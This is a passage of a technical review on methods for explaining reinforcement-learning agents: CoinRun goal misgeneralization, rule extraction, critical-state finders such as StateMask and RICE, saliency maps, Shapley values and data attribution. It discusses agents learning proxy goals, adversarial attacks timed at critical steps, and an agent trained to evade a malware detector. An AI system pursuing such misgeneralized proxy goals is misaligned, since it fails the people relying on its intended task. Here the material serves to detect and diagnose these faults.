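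The experimenters tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

If object A scores one point higher than the other object in a pair, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although their training had never required any.

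Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

It isn't clear how far this extends beyond their mazes, because they used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one seed per agent. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, although both teams used PPO with networks designed for images.

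### Can wider testing replace explanation?

The CoinRun case supports the view that finding such faults doesn't require explanations. A tester can change the environment and watch what the agent does, without examining its network. This works for any kind of agent, and because the tester observes behaviour directly, they don't have to worry about whether an explanation is faithful.

However, someone has to think of the right change. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they knew it was always in the same place. The 100,000 training levels varied in many other ways, but a million more of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. In Pong, the right change was to the opponent's behaviour, which Delfosse and colleagues tried after the decision tree had drawn their attention to the paddle.

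Programs can do part of the search. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has a moved coin, and the agent always misses it. Its average return is still 9.99 out of 10, so training on the average does little to correct the mistake. Its regret in that level is 10, so a program that looks for high regret will select the level repeatedly. In the experiments, these methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

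*EnvHarness* (2026) describes a program that watches an agent and combines changes to its environment to expose that agent's weaknesses. The program needs only the agent's outputs. But an automatic search can only test changes it can generate. If a level generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin both have zero regret in every level it generates.

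An explanation can suggest a change to the test environment that a tester would otherwise have missed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* gives an example from a grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task, but its decision tree had only two rules: keep an empty space on the left, which amounted to following the wall, and don't step into lava. It had no rule for finding the goal or getting around the lava. The experimenters therefore built test environments with the goal and the lava in random places.

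## What do extracted rules and key moments add?

An action count leaves out the situations in which an agent takes an action and how the action affects the result. Rules like the two in that decision tree describe those situations. Other methods identify key moments, the steps at which a different action would have changed the return.

### Learning rules from an agent's records

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning rules that imitate an agent. The method needs only a record of what the agent observed and did, and it does not change the agent or look inside its network.

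The analyst first chooses predicates, which are statements about an observation that can be true or false. For the corridor robot, "cart ahead" and "clear ahead" would be enough. Each step of the record then becomes an example. If the robot waited in front of a cart, the example consists of the fact "cart ahead", an action the rules must produce (wait) and an action they must not produce (move forward).

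A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. For a robot that waits only for carts, it would find two rules, "wait if there is a cart ahead" and "move forward if the way is clear". The rule "wait if there is a cart ahead and the robot is in cell 3" would fit the examples just as well, because carts only stand in the doorway at cell 4. ILASP returns the shorter rule, which is easier to read but also applies to carts in other cells, where nobody has seen what the robot does.

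Such rules would distinguish the safe robot from the backwards one, even though the two had the same action frequencies, entropy and divergence. For the backwards robot, ILASP would learn "move forward if there is a cart ahead".

### Four metrics for rules

The activation rate of an action measures how often the rules agree with the agent when it takes that action:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps on which the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules produce } a}{\text{steps on which the agent takes } a}$$

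Feature coverage is the share of all the conditions in the rules that use a given predicate. For example, after training, one warehouse robot had two rules for the load action, which picks up a shelf or puts it down. The first applies when the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at distance zero to both the east and the south, presumably directly above the robot. The second applies when the robot is carrying an unrequested shelf, the goal is to the west, and another robot is at most one cell away in that direction.

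Not counting the distance limits, these rules contain six conditions. Two concern what the robot is carrying and two concern requested shelves, so these predicates have a coverage of 33% each. One condition concerns the goal and one concerns another robot, which gives those predicates 17% each. Coverage does not depend on how often each rule applies. The rule for putting a shelf down supplies half of the conditions even if the robot uses it once in a thousand steps.

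Syntactic distance compares the wording of two rule sets. If B₁ and B₂ are the lists of conditions under which each set produces a given action, it is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

Semantic distance uses the same formula to compare the actions the two rule sets produce for the same observation, and averages the result over many observations. Suppose one rule set makes the corridor robot wait when its sensor reports a cart, and another makes it wait when the warning light is on. The two sets share no conditions, so their syntactic distance is 1. While the light works, they produce the same actions, so their semantic distance is 0.

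Syntactic distance counts "a cart within one cell" and "a cart within two cells" as completely different conditions, so it can stay high when the rules are nearly the same. The formula for semantic distance becomes 0/0 if neither rule set produces any action for an observation, and the result then depends on whether the program counts that case as agreement.

### Rules for driving and for fetching shelves

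Veronese and colleagues first tried their method on a simulated car that had to cross a junction among other vehicles. The car could slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. According to the final rules, its choice depended mainly on its distance from vehicles crossing the junction, and it accelerated only when none was in the way. Activation rates were high for slowing down and accelerating but lower for keeping speed, which the car did in many different situations. Counting actions would have shown how often the car chose each one, but not under what conditions.

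The predicates for vehicles in front and in the same lane had very low coverage. This doesn't show that the car's network ignored lanes, because if two predicates carry much the same information, the shortest rules need only one of them.

In the warehouse, the experimenters trained two robots with MAPPO, using ten seeds, and learned new rules at several checkpoints during training. The task differed slightly from the one Khlifi and colleagues studied, since the robots could see three cells in each direction instead of one and episodes lasted 100 steps instead of 500. The activation rate of the whole rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The rate for the load action rose considerably, while the rates for moving forward and turning barely changed.

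The return curve could not have shown this difference between actions. Veronese and colleagues think it arises because loading has a single, unmistakable effect, whereas movements can replace one another. For example, three left turns are as good as one right turn. They also trained agents in a pursuit game where each action moves the agent directly up, down, left or right. Movement had much higher activation rates there, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

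The activation rate in the warehouse levelled off before the return did, and Veronese and colleagues take this to mean that the policy had converged early. But ILASP learned a new set of rules at each checkpoint, so a steady rate means only that each set fitted the robot's behaviour about as well as the one before. The rules could have been different every time. The distances between different agents' rules kept changing even after the return had settled, which also suggests that the policies were still changing.

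Comparing agents gave more useful results. The two warehouse robots' rules produced increasingly similar actions, except for right turns, although their wording remained different. In the pursuit game, two defenders had to keep an adversary away from a target. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's, perhaps because each defender covered a different place.

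Extracting rules is sometimes a needlessly indirect way to learn something about an agent. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero during training, and the experimenters found that this was because the adversary had almost stopped moving vertically. Counting its actions would have shown that directly.

### What a high activation rate can hide

The activation rate covers only the steps on which the agent took a given action. Suppose a robot loads on 40 steps and the rules produce loading on 36 of them. The activation rate is 0.90. It is still 0.90 if the rules also produce loading on 200 steps when the robot did something else, although they are then right on only 36 of the 236 steps where they produce it. A rule that always produced loading would have a rate of 1.00.

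Statisticians call this kind of measure recall, the share of real cases that a rule catches. Precision, the share of the rule's predictions that are correct, is 15% in this example. Veronese and colleagues say the activation rate shows the precision of rules, but their formula doesn't measure precision.

As a safeguard, each example lists the actions that the rules must not produce. A rule that always produced the loading action would contradict every example in which the robot did something else. If ILASP satisfied every example, the rules would make no false predictions on the record they came from.

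But in that case, every action would also have an activation rate of 1.00 on that record, and the reported rates are far lower. Either ILASP left many examples unexplained or the experimenters calculated the rates on other runs. In both cases, the rules could make false predictions, which none of the four metrics counts. Some exceptions are unavoidable anyway, since an agent that chooses at random will sometimes act differently in identical situations.

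The safeguard gives no protection when the rules are used in a new environment. Veronese and colleagues applied the rules from the small warehouse to runs in a larger one and in versions with only one requested shelf at a time. The activation rate for loading stayed high while the others generally fell, so the researchers recommend reusing the loading rules in harder tasks. But a rule that produced loading far too often would also have kept a high rate. Reporting precision alongside the activation rate would show whether the loading rules had this fault, and it requires only the same records.

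The figure of almost 30% for the whole rule set is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, it can be calculated by adding up the rates of the individual actions. But rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 add up to 2.2, and a share can't be greater than 1. If the warehouse figure is a sum, the rate for loading never exceeded 30%, but if it is an average over four actions, that rate could have been much higher. It would be clearer to report the share of all steps on which the rules produced the robot's action and no other.

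### The choice of predicates

Extracted rules can contain only the predicates the analyst has provided. Suppose a corridor robot responds to the warning light, but the analyst provides predicates only for the cart. ILASP will learn a rule that the robot waits for carts, and the rule's activation rate will be 1.00 as long as the light works.

The warehouse predicates described what a robot was carrying and the positions of requested shelves, goals and other robots, but not which way the robot was facing. If "north" meant a fixed direction on the grid rather than "straight ahead", the rules could not specify whether moving forward would bring the robot closer to a shelf. That could have kept the activation rates for movement low even if the robots moved quite systematically. The higher rates in the pursuit game fit this explanation, because agents there don't face in any direction.

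The list of actions matters as much as the list of predicates. Veronese and colleagues list moving forward, turning left, turning right and loading. They leave out doing nothing, which Khlifi and colleagues' successful robots probably relied on, so the extracted rules can't explain when or why warehouse robots wait. The counts left open whether the robots waited to avoid jams. Adding the missing action, and a predicate for a loaded teammate in the same corridor, would address that question. If the robots did wait for that reason, ILASP should find a rule that links waiting to a loaded teammate in the corridor.

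Veronese and colleagues also tested the importance of each predicate by randomly changing its values, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recalculating the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot carried or the positions of requested shelves. It fell least when they changed the positions of other robots, so the researchers suggest that this predicate could be dropped. But they altered only the input to the rules, not the input to the robot's network, so their results show which facts the rules depend on, not whether the robots respond to one another. To test that, the experimenters would have to move one robot and see what the other does.

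### Finding the moments that matter

Someone with only a few minutes to watch an agent needs to know which moments to watch. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the agent's action values to select moments for a short summary. It treats a state as important if the values of the available actions differ widely, because a wrong choice there would greatly reduce the expected reward. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour.

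In cell 3, the corridor robot's two action values are only 0.73 apart when the way is clear but 16.6 apart when a cart is ahead. The state with the cart would therefore come first in the summary, even though it is rare. A variant of the method adds a state only if it differs enough from those already chosen, so that the summary doesn't consist of five nearly identical cart states. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better with these summaries than with simpler ones.

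The gaps come from the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong exactly where the agent fails. A robot that has hardly ever met a cart might estimate a value of 6.8 for driving on and 6.6 for waiting. The gap would be only 0.2, so the summary would leave out the most dangerous moment. The method also needs action values, which policy-gradient agents such as MAPPO do not normally estimate.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach that requires only recorded states, actions and rewards. It trains a model to predict the final result of a run, such as a win or a loss, from everything that happened in it. The model converts each time step into a number, taking into account its similarity to other steps and other runs, and then predicts the result from a weighted sum of these numbers. Steps with large weights are treated as important.

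The basic version uses the same weights for every run, so step 40 is equally important in every game, whatever happened in it. To explain a particular run, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones. They also built a version in which a small network sets the weights separately for each run.

The model correctly predicted the results of 99.9% of Pong games, according to the supplement to *EDGE*. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a rival model that could not recognise lost games at all still predicted 88.9% correctly. More importantly, a step can predict the result without having caused it. A car that is already skidding towards a wall will almost certainly crash, so the skid predicts the crash well, but the decision that mattered came earlier, when the car could still have braked.

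### Learning which actions can be random

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find important steps by interfering with the agent's actions. They train a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act normally or replace its action with a random one. The agent itself doesn't change. The mask learns to randomise many steps while keeping the average return as close as possible to its original value:

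$$\min\; \big|\,\eta(\text{agent with mask}) - \eta(\text{agent alone})\,\big|$$

Here η is the expected return. The mask must randomise at least a minimum share of steps, since otherwise it could leave every action unchanged. The important steps are those it almost never randomises. In ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most.

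This is better evidence than a prediction, because the training involves changing the agent's actions. It could also help with the warehouse, where counts of action 0 couldn't show which waits were useful. A mask trained on one of the successful robots should randomise many of the idle waits but not the useful ones, where random movement would reduce deliveries.

The mask would not help explain why the Q-learners failed. They delivered almost nothing, so it could randomise every step without lowering the return. Another weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that helpful and harmful steps in the same run can cancel out. If randomising one step loses a point and randomising another gains one, the mask can randomise both without changing the return, even though both steps mattered.

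### Did the chosen steps matter?

To test their explanations, Cheng and colleagues let the agent play normally until the start of the stretch that a method had marked as most important. They forced it to act at random during that stretch, then let it finish normally. If the stretch really mattered, the result should change a lot. The fidelity score, as their later work defines it, is

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

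where d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the run. A stretch that makes up 10% of the run and causes half of the maximum change scores log 5, or 1.6 with natural logarithms. If it took 40% of the run to cause the same change, the score would be only 0.2.

StateMask had the highest scores in every game tested. However, the test suits it, because both the test and the mask's training randomise actions. A method that looked for steps where one particular mistake would be disastrous might do worse on this test and still be useful.

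The experimenters also attacked agents at the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. In a separate experiment, they tried to improve the agents by training them further from critical moments. The table shows the resulting changes in win rate, in percentage points. LazyMDP is similar to HIGHLIGHTS in that it measures the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all actions.

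| Game | Attack, EDGE | Attack, LazyMDP | Attack, StateMask | Retraining, EDGE | Retraining, StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −36.2 | −84.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −28.9 | −35.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −25.2 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −72.0 | −83.0 | not tested | not tested |

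The attacks show that the chosen steps mattered a great deal, but StateMask's lead over the next-best method in Connect 4 and StarCraft II was within the variation between repetitions. Another method in the comparison, for which Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source, lowered the Pong agent's win rate by only 0.4 points. That method ranks states by their overall value, while HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the gaps between action values, so the result is not evidence against HIGHLIGHTS.

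Retraining improved win rates by at most 2.4 points. Knowing when an agent is vulnerable was evidently much more useful for defeating it than for improving it. The table doesn't show whether the same amount of ordinary training would have helped as much.

### Can retraining from key moments repair an agent?

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, answered that question with a new retraining method. Each training episode begins either at the usual starting point or at the most critical state of a recent run. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table gives average final rewards for six of their eight tasks. "More PPO" means ordinary further training, and "random states" means RICE with states picked at random from the agent's runs instead of critical ones.

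| Task | Before | More PPO | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
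| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

Retraining the driving and network-defence agents only from critical states made them worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since an agent that always starts in a critical state gets little practice in others. Their tests of different mixtures support this, with poor results when all or none of the episodes began at critical states and the best results when a quarter or half did.

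The comparison with random states shows how much the explanation contributed. In the four tasks with simulated robots, random states gave 86% to 94% of RICE's improvement, so identifying the critical states added little. In driving they gave only 21%, and in network defence they made the agent worse, so identifying the critical states clearly helped in these two tasks.

A higher average reward doesn't prove that a particular fault has gone. Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even though the agent already acts perfectly in it, in which case practising there achieves little. They suggest filtering critical states by the size of the agent's prediction errors or by whether its policy there has settled. Both are simple measurements, and they would identify the critical states where the agent still goes wrong, which an explanation alone can't do.

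RICE also uses a simplified mask that could overlook the agent's worst mistakes. This mask is trained to maximise the return rather than keep it unchanged, and it gets a small bonus for every step it randomises. Cheng and colleagues justify the change by assuming that random actions are never better, on average, than the agent's own, which is false wherever the agent blunders. When the reckless corridor robot meets a cart, it drives on and gets −10, whereas choosing at random between driving and waiting would be worth about −1.7. The simplified mask would therefore randomise that step and mark it as unimportant, although it is the robot's only failure point. The original mask is less prone to this problem because it is trained to avoid changing the return, even for the better.

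In the original StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues tried a mask that simply maximised the return and found that it gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents. In the RICE experiments, however, the original and simplified masks had similar fidelity scores and led to similar improvements. These similarities are reassuring about average performance in those tasks, but not about rare blunders.

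RICE helps little when an agent hardly ever reaches the states a good policy would visit. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, only the exploration bonus is then left to help the agent improve. The Q-learners in the warehouse probably had this problem, since almost none of their runs contained a delivery whose critical steps they could have practised.

### When without why

Later methods can find key moments in more settings. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts returns from video, without a record of the agent's actions, then hides parts of the video to find which moments the prediction depends on. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe AIRS, another method from 2023, which estimates each state's contribution separately for every run. They warn that methods of this kind depend on the quality of the recorded runs and can't assess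 states missing from them.

StateMask can explain only one member of a team at a time. This could be misleading in the warehouse, where a robot's action may seem unimportant because a teammate makes up for it. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the approach to several agents, which share information about the states in which their actions were randomised.

None of these methods shows what an agent responds to at a key moment. In Pong, StateMask rated frames as most important when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and least important when it was flying towards the opponent. Cheng and colleagues note that this agrees with human intuition. But an agent that ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle would probably produce the same ranking, because it also has to be in the right place when the ball arrives. Someone who saw only the highlighted frames might wrongly conclude that this agent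 was responding to the ball.

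## Can an explanation show what an agent relies on and where that came from?

Saliency maps and Shapley values are meant to identify which parts of an observation affect an agent's decisions or its return, which a list of key moments does not show. Data attribution is meant to identify the training experience that led to a behaviour. All these methods estimate what would happen if the agent's input, training or policy were altered, so their results depend on which alteration the researcher chooses.

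### Blurring parts of the picture

The importance maps that gave no hint of the fault in Pong are also known as saliency maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make such maps by blurring. They take one frame of a game, blur a small patch of it, and give the agent both versions. They then compare the scores that the policy network computes for each action before softmax turns them into probabilities. The saliency of a patch is

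$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (u_a - u'_a)^2$$

where u_a is the score of action a for the original frame and u′_a is its score for the blurred one. Repeating this for every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 image. The results, enlarged to the size of the frame, form the map. A second map shows how much each patch affects the critic's estimate of the state's value.

Blurring removes information while adding as little as possible. A grey square would also hide the ball in Pong, but it would put a new object on the screen. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that perturb the image, including one that hides random parts of it.

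Suppose the corridor robot has a camera, and in front of a cart its network outputs a score of 2.0 for waiting and 0.5 for driving on. Blurring the cart changes the scores to 0.8 and 1.1, so the cart's saliency is ½ × (1.2² + 0.6²) = 0.9, and the probability of waiting falls from 82% to 43%. If blurring a clock on the wall raises both scores by 1, the clock's saliency is 1.0, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The clock would look more important than the cart even though it has no effect on what the robot does. Greydanus and colleagues used scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

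They tested their method on agents with a known weakness. They added pixels encoding an expert agent's most probable action to the top of each frame. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints on the screen, while a control group saw random pixels in the same place. Both groups matched or exceeded human scores, and the experimenters couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games tested.

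The maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues find a fault in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts. Based on the maps, the agents didn't seem to be tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the reward and found that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

Their interpretation of a Pong agent is less certain. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this particular opponent, but they didn't test this by changing how the opponent played. The Pong agents in the later experiments described above relied on the opponent's paddle, which this map did not highlight. Those were different agents, so both accounts could be right.

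### Moving the objects instead

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. For example, one was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something.

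Blurring changes the pixels without changing the game, and it produces images that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore used a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects. If an agent has learned a general concept, such as "a gap in the wall", the saliency should move with the object. They trained one agent for each of two games and tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

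The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the experimenters moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent hadn't learned about tunnels in general. But the experimenters measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still have aimed at some of the moved tunnels.

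The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to navigate the board. The experimenters tried fixing the displayed score, making it count down, resetting it from time to time, and replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed in every condition, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it did not show how the agent used the score or how much harm a wrong one would do.

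The evidence did not support the third claim, that the Amidar agent paid more attention to nearby enemies, though this had seemed obvious to people watching the saliency maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between saliency and distance was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. This is consistent with the success with hint pixels, because the experimenters in that test already knew which cue mattered and only had to check whether the map highlighted it. In Breakout and Amidar, people saw a highlighted region and had to guess what the agent was doing with it.

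### Dividing the credit between features

When an observation is a list of features rather than an image, researchers often use Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join the others, taken over every possible order of joining. For an agent, the features of the observation are the players, and feature i receives

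$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all n features, and v(C) is the quantity to be explained when the agent is given only the features in C. With two features, the formula averages what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that the result depends on the choice of v. Their first example is a small grid world where moving north is always best. If v is the agent's estimate of its return, the agent's row receives a contribution of −0.5 in one cell, because knowing the row lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north anyway, so its actual return doesn't depend on knowing its row. In another example, an agent at a junction turns left if it sees a road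 sign and right otherwise. Both routes are equally short, so the sign affects the agent's action but not its performance.

They therefore propose using the return itself for v. To calculate it, they hide some features in a given state and let the agent act as it does, on average, in all the states that match the features it can still see. They applied this to a taxi that first has to pick up a passenger. Knowing the passenger's location contributed a great deal, as expected. Knowing the destination made the taxi perform worse, because when the passenger's location was hidden, the taxi was more likely to drive to the destination with nobody on board.

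The corridor robot example shows how to calculate the values and also illustrates a weakness. Suppose a cart always blocks the doorway when the robot arrives and leaves one step later. A warning light stays on while the cart is there, and the robot relies only on this light. Half of the robot's observations in front of the doorway show both the cart and the lit warning light, and the other half show neither. When the cart is there, waiting is worth 6.6 and driving on is worth −10.

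| Features known | Return, using only combinations that occur | Return, filling in hidden features independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Sensor only | 6.6 | −1.7 |
| Light only | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Both | 6.6 | 6.6 |

With neither feature known, the robot waits half the time. The middle column follows the method of Beechey and colleagues. In the past, whenever the sensor reported a cart, the light was also on and the robot waited, so knowing the sensor reading is as good as knowing the light. Each feature adds 8.3 if it is made known first and nothing if it is made known second, so each receives about 4.1, which gives the sensor half the credit even though the robot ignores it.

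The right-hand column fills in a hidden light at random, regardless of what the sensor reports. The sensor now gets 0 and the light gets 8.3, which correctly shows what the robot relies on. However, the calculation tests the robot on a cart with no light, a combination it has never encountered, and a complicated network may respond arbitrarily to such an input. The popular package SHAP fills in each hidden feature independently of the others, and Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work on agents for using it without considering this problem.

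The first version measures how useful the information in a feature is, and the second measures how the network responds to that feature. When cues always agree, only the second can show which cue an agent follows. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which develops the first version further, warns that its values measure statistical contributions rather than causal mechanisms.

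Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, and twenty features have more than a million. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by training one network to predict how the agent would act with some features missing, and another to output the contributions directly. They prove that ideal networks would give the exact values, but real networks add errors.

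### Does performance depend on the important features?

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested whether SHAP identifies the features an agent needs to do well. They used six simulated control tasks, five of which involved moving robots. They measured each feature's importance as the average size of its SHAP contribution to the agent's actions over 1,000 observations. They then replaced the feature with its average value, so the agent could no longer see it change, and measured the return over 100 episodes. If SHAP identified the right features, replacing those it rated highly would lower the return most, and the correlation between importance and return would be close to −1.

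| Task | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | −0.04 |

SHAP was a good guide in the two simplest tasks, a rough one in the next three, and useless for the Hopper. Hiding any of the Hopper's 11 features caused almost the same drastic fall in return. Videos of the failures showed the robot falling over or otherwise ending the episode early. SHAP measured each feature's effect on actions, but a feature with only a small effect on each action may still be essential for keeping the robot upright. Part of the fall in return may also come from the test itself, since the robot wasn't trained on inputs in which a joint angle never changes.

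Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new Hoppers, each without access to one of the features. For eight of the eleven features, the new robots earned around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. Most of these features are therefore not individually necessary for hopping, although the original robot depended on all of them. Hiding a feature from a trained agent shows whether that agent relies on it, but testing whether the task requires the feature means retraining without it.

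### Tracing a behaviour to past experience

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training experience contributed to what an agent learned. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, developed a version for PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy with it. Each record in the batch contains an observation, the action taken, its reward, and an estimate of its advantage, which is how much better or worse the action was than expected.

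The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists how much that quantity would change if each weight of the network rose slightly. For each record, Hu and colleagues compute one gradient for the training objective, which gives the direction in which that record pushes the weights. They compute another for the behaviour they want to explain, such as the probability of a particular action. The influence of record i is the sum of their products over all the updates j that used the record:

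$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here θ_j denotes the network's weights at update j, f is the target behaviour, and L is the training objective for record z_i. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradient for "wait in front of a cart" is (3, 1). A record that pushes the weights in the direction (2, −1) has an influence of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so it made waiting more likely. One that pushes them in the direction (−1, 2) has an influence of −1, so it made waiting slightly less likely.

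Hu and colleagues first used an estimate of the return as the target, to find the records that did the most harm. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, many of these records had badly wrong advantage estimates, often positive for poor actions and negative for good ones. They confirmed this by simulating many runs from each state and action and calculating how good the action really was. This diagnosis is more specific than a flat return curve could provide, because it points to the critic, which supplies the expectations behind the estimates.

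They also traced how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed better than expected or another action worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records were those in which the driver was close behind another vehicle. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise. The probability of slowing down in the target situation rose throughout, so plotting it would not have shown that the driver had begun to take the traffic into account.

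Hu and colleagues tested the scores by using them to find and remove harmful records before each update. Agents then learned faster and reached higher returns across standard tasks. This shows that the scores contain useful information about harmful records in general, but not that any single record's score is accurate.

The scores also cover only one round of training, but experience from that round changes the policy, which then collects different experience in the next. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines influence as the change in the final result if one use of a record were left out and all later training were rerun. In a lunar landing task, some records seemed harmful in the short term but were beneficial later. Single-round scores also overrated experience from late in an episode.

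Rerunning the training for every record would take far too long, so they estimate the result by following a small change in the weights through the later updates. To check these estimates, they removed groups of records in two of the robot tasks, trained again for two rounds with newly collected experience, and compared the results with the predictions. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the actual changes. The simple comparison of gradients, on which the method of Hu and colleagues is based, had correlations of 0.06, which was no better than chance, and 0.14.

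Even the better estimates only weakly predict what would have happened without a particular experience. Some of the error in the test may be unavoidable, because collecting new experience is partly random. But the test covered only two rounds, and training often takes hundreds, so predictions about a whole training run could be much worse.

### The smallest change to a policy

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the result to change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of someone refused a loan who wants to know how to change the application so that it succeeds. For an agent, the equivalent would be the smallest change to an observation that leads to a different action.

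A 2023 method called COUNTERPOL changes the policy instead. As Rachum and colleagues describe it, COUNTERPOL looks for the policy closest to the original that earns a chosen return:

$$\min_{\pi}\; |J(\pi) - R_{\text{target}}| + k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

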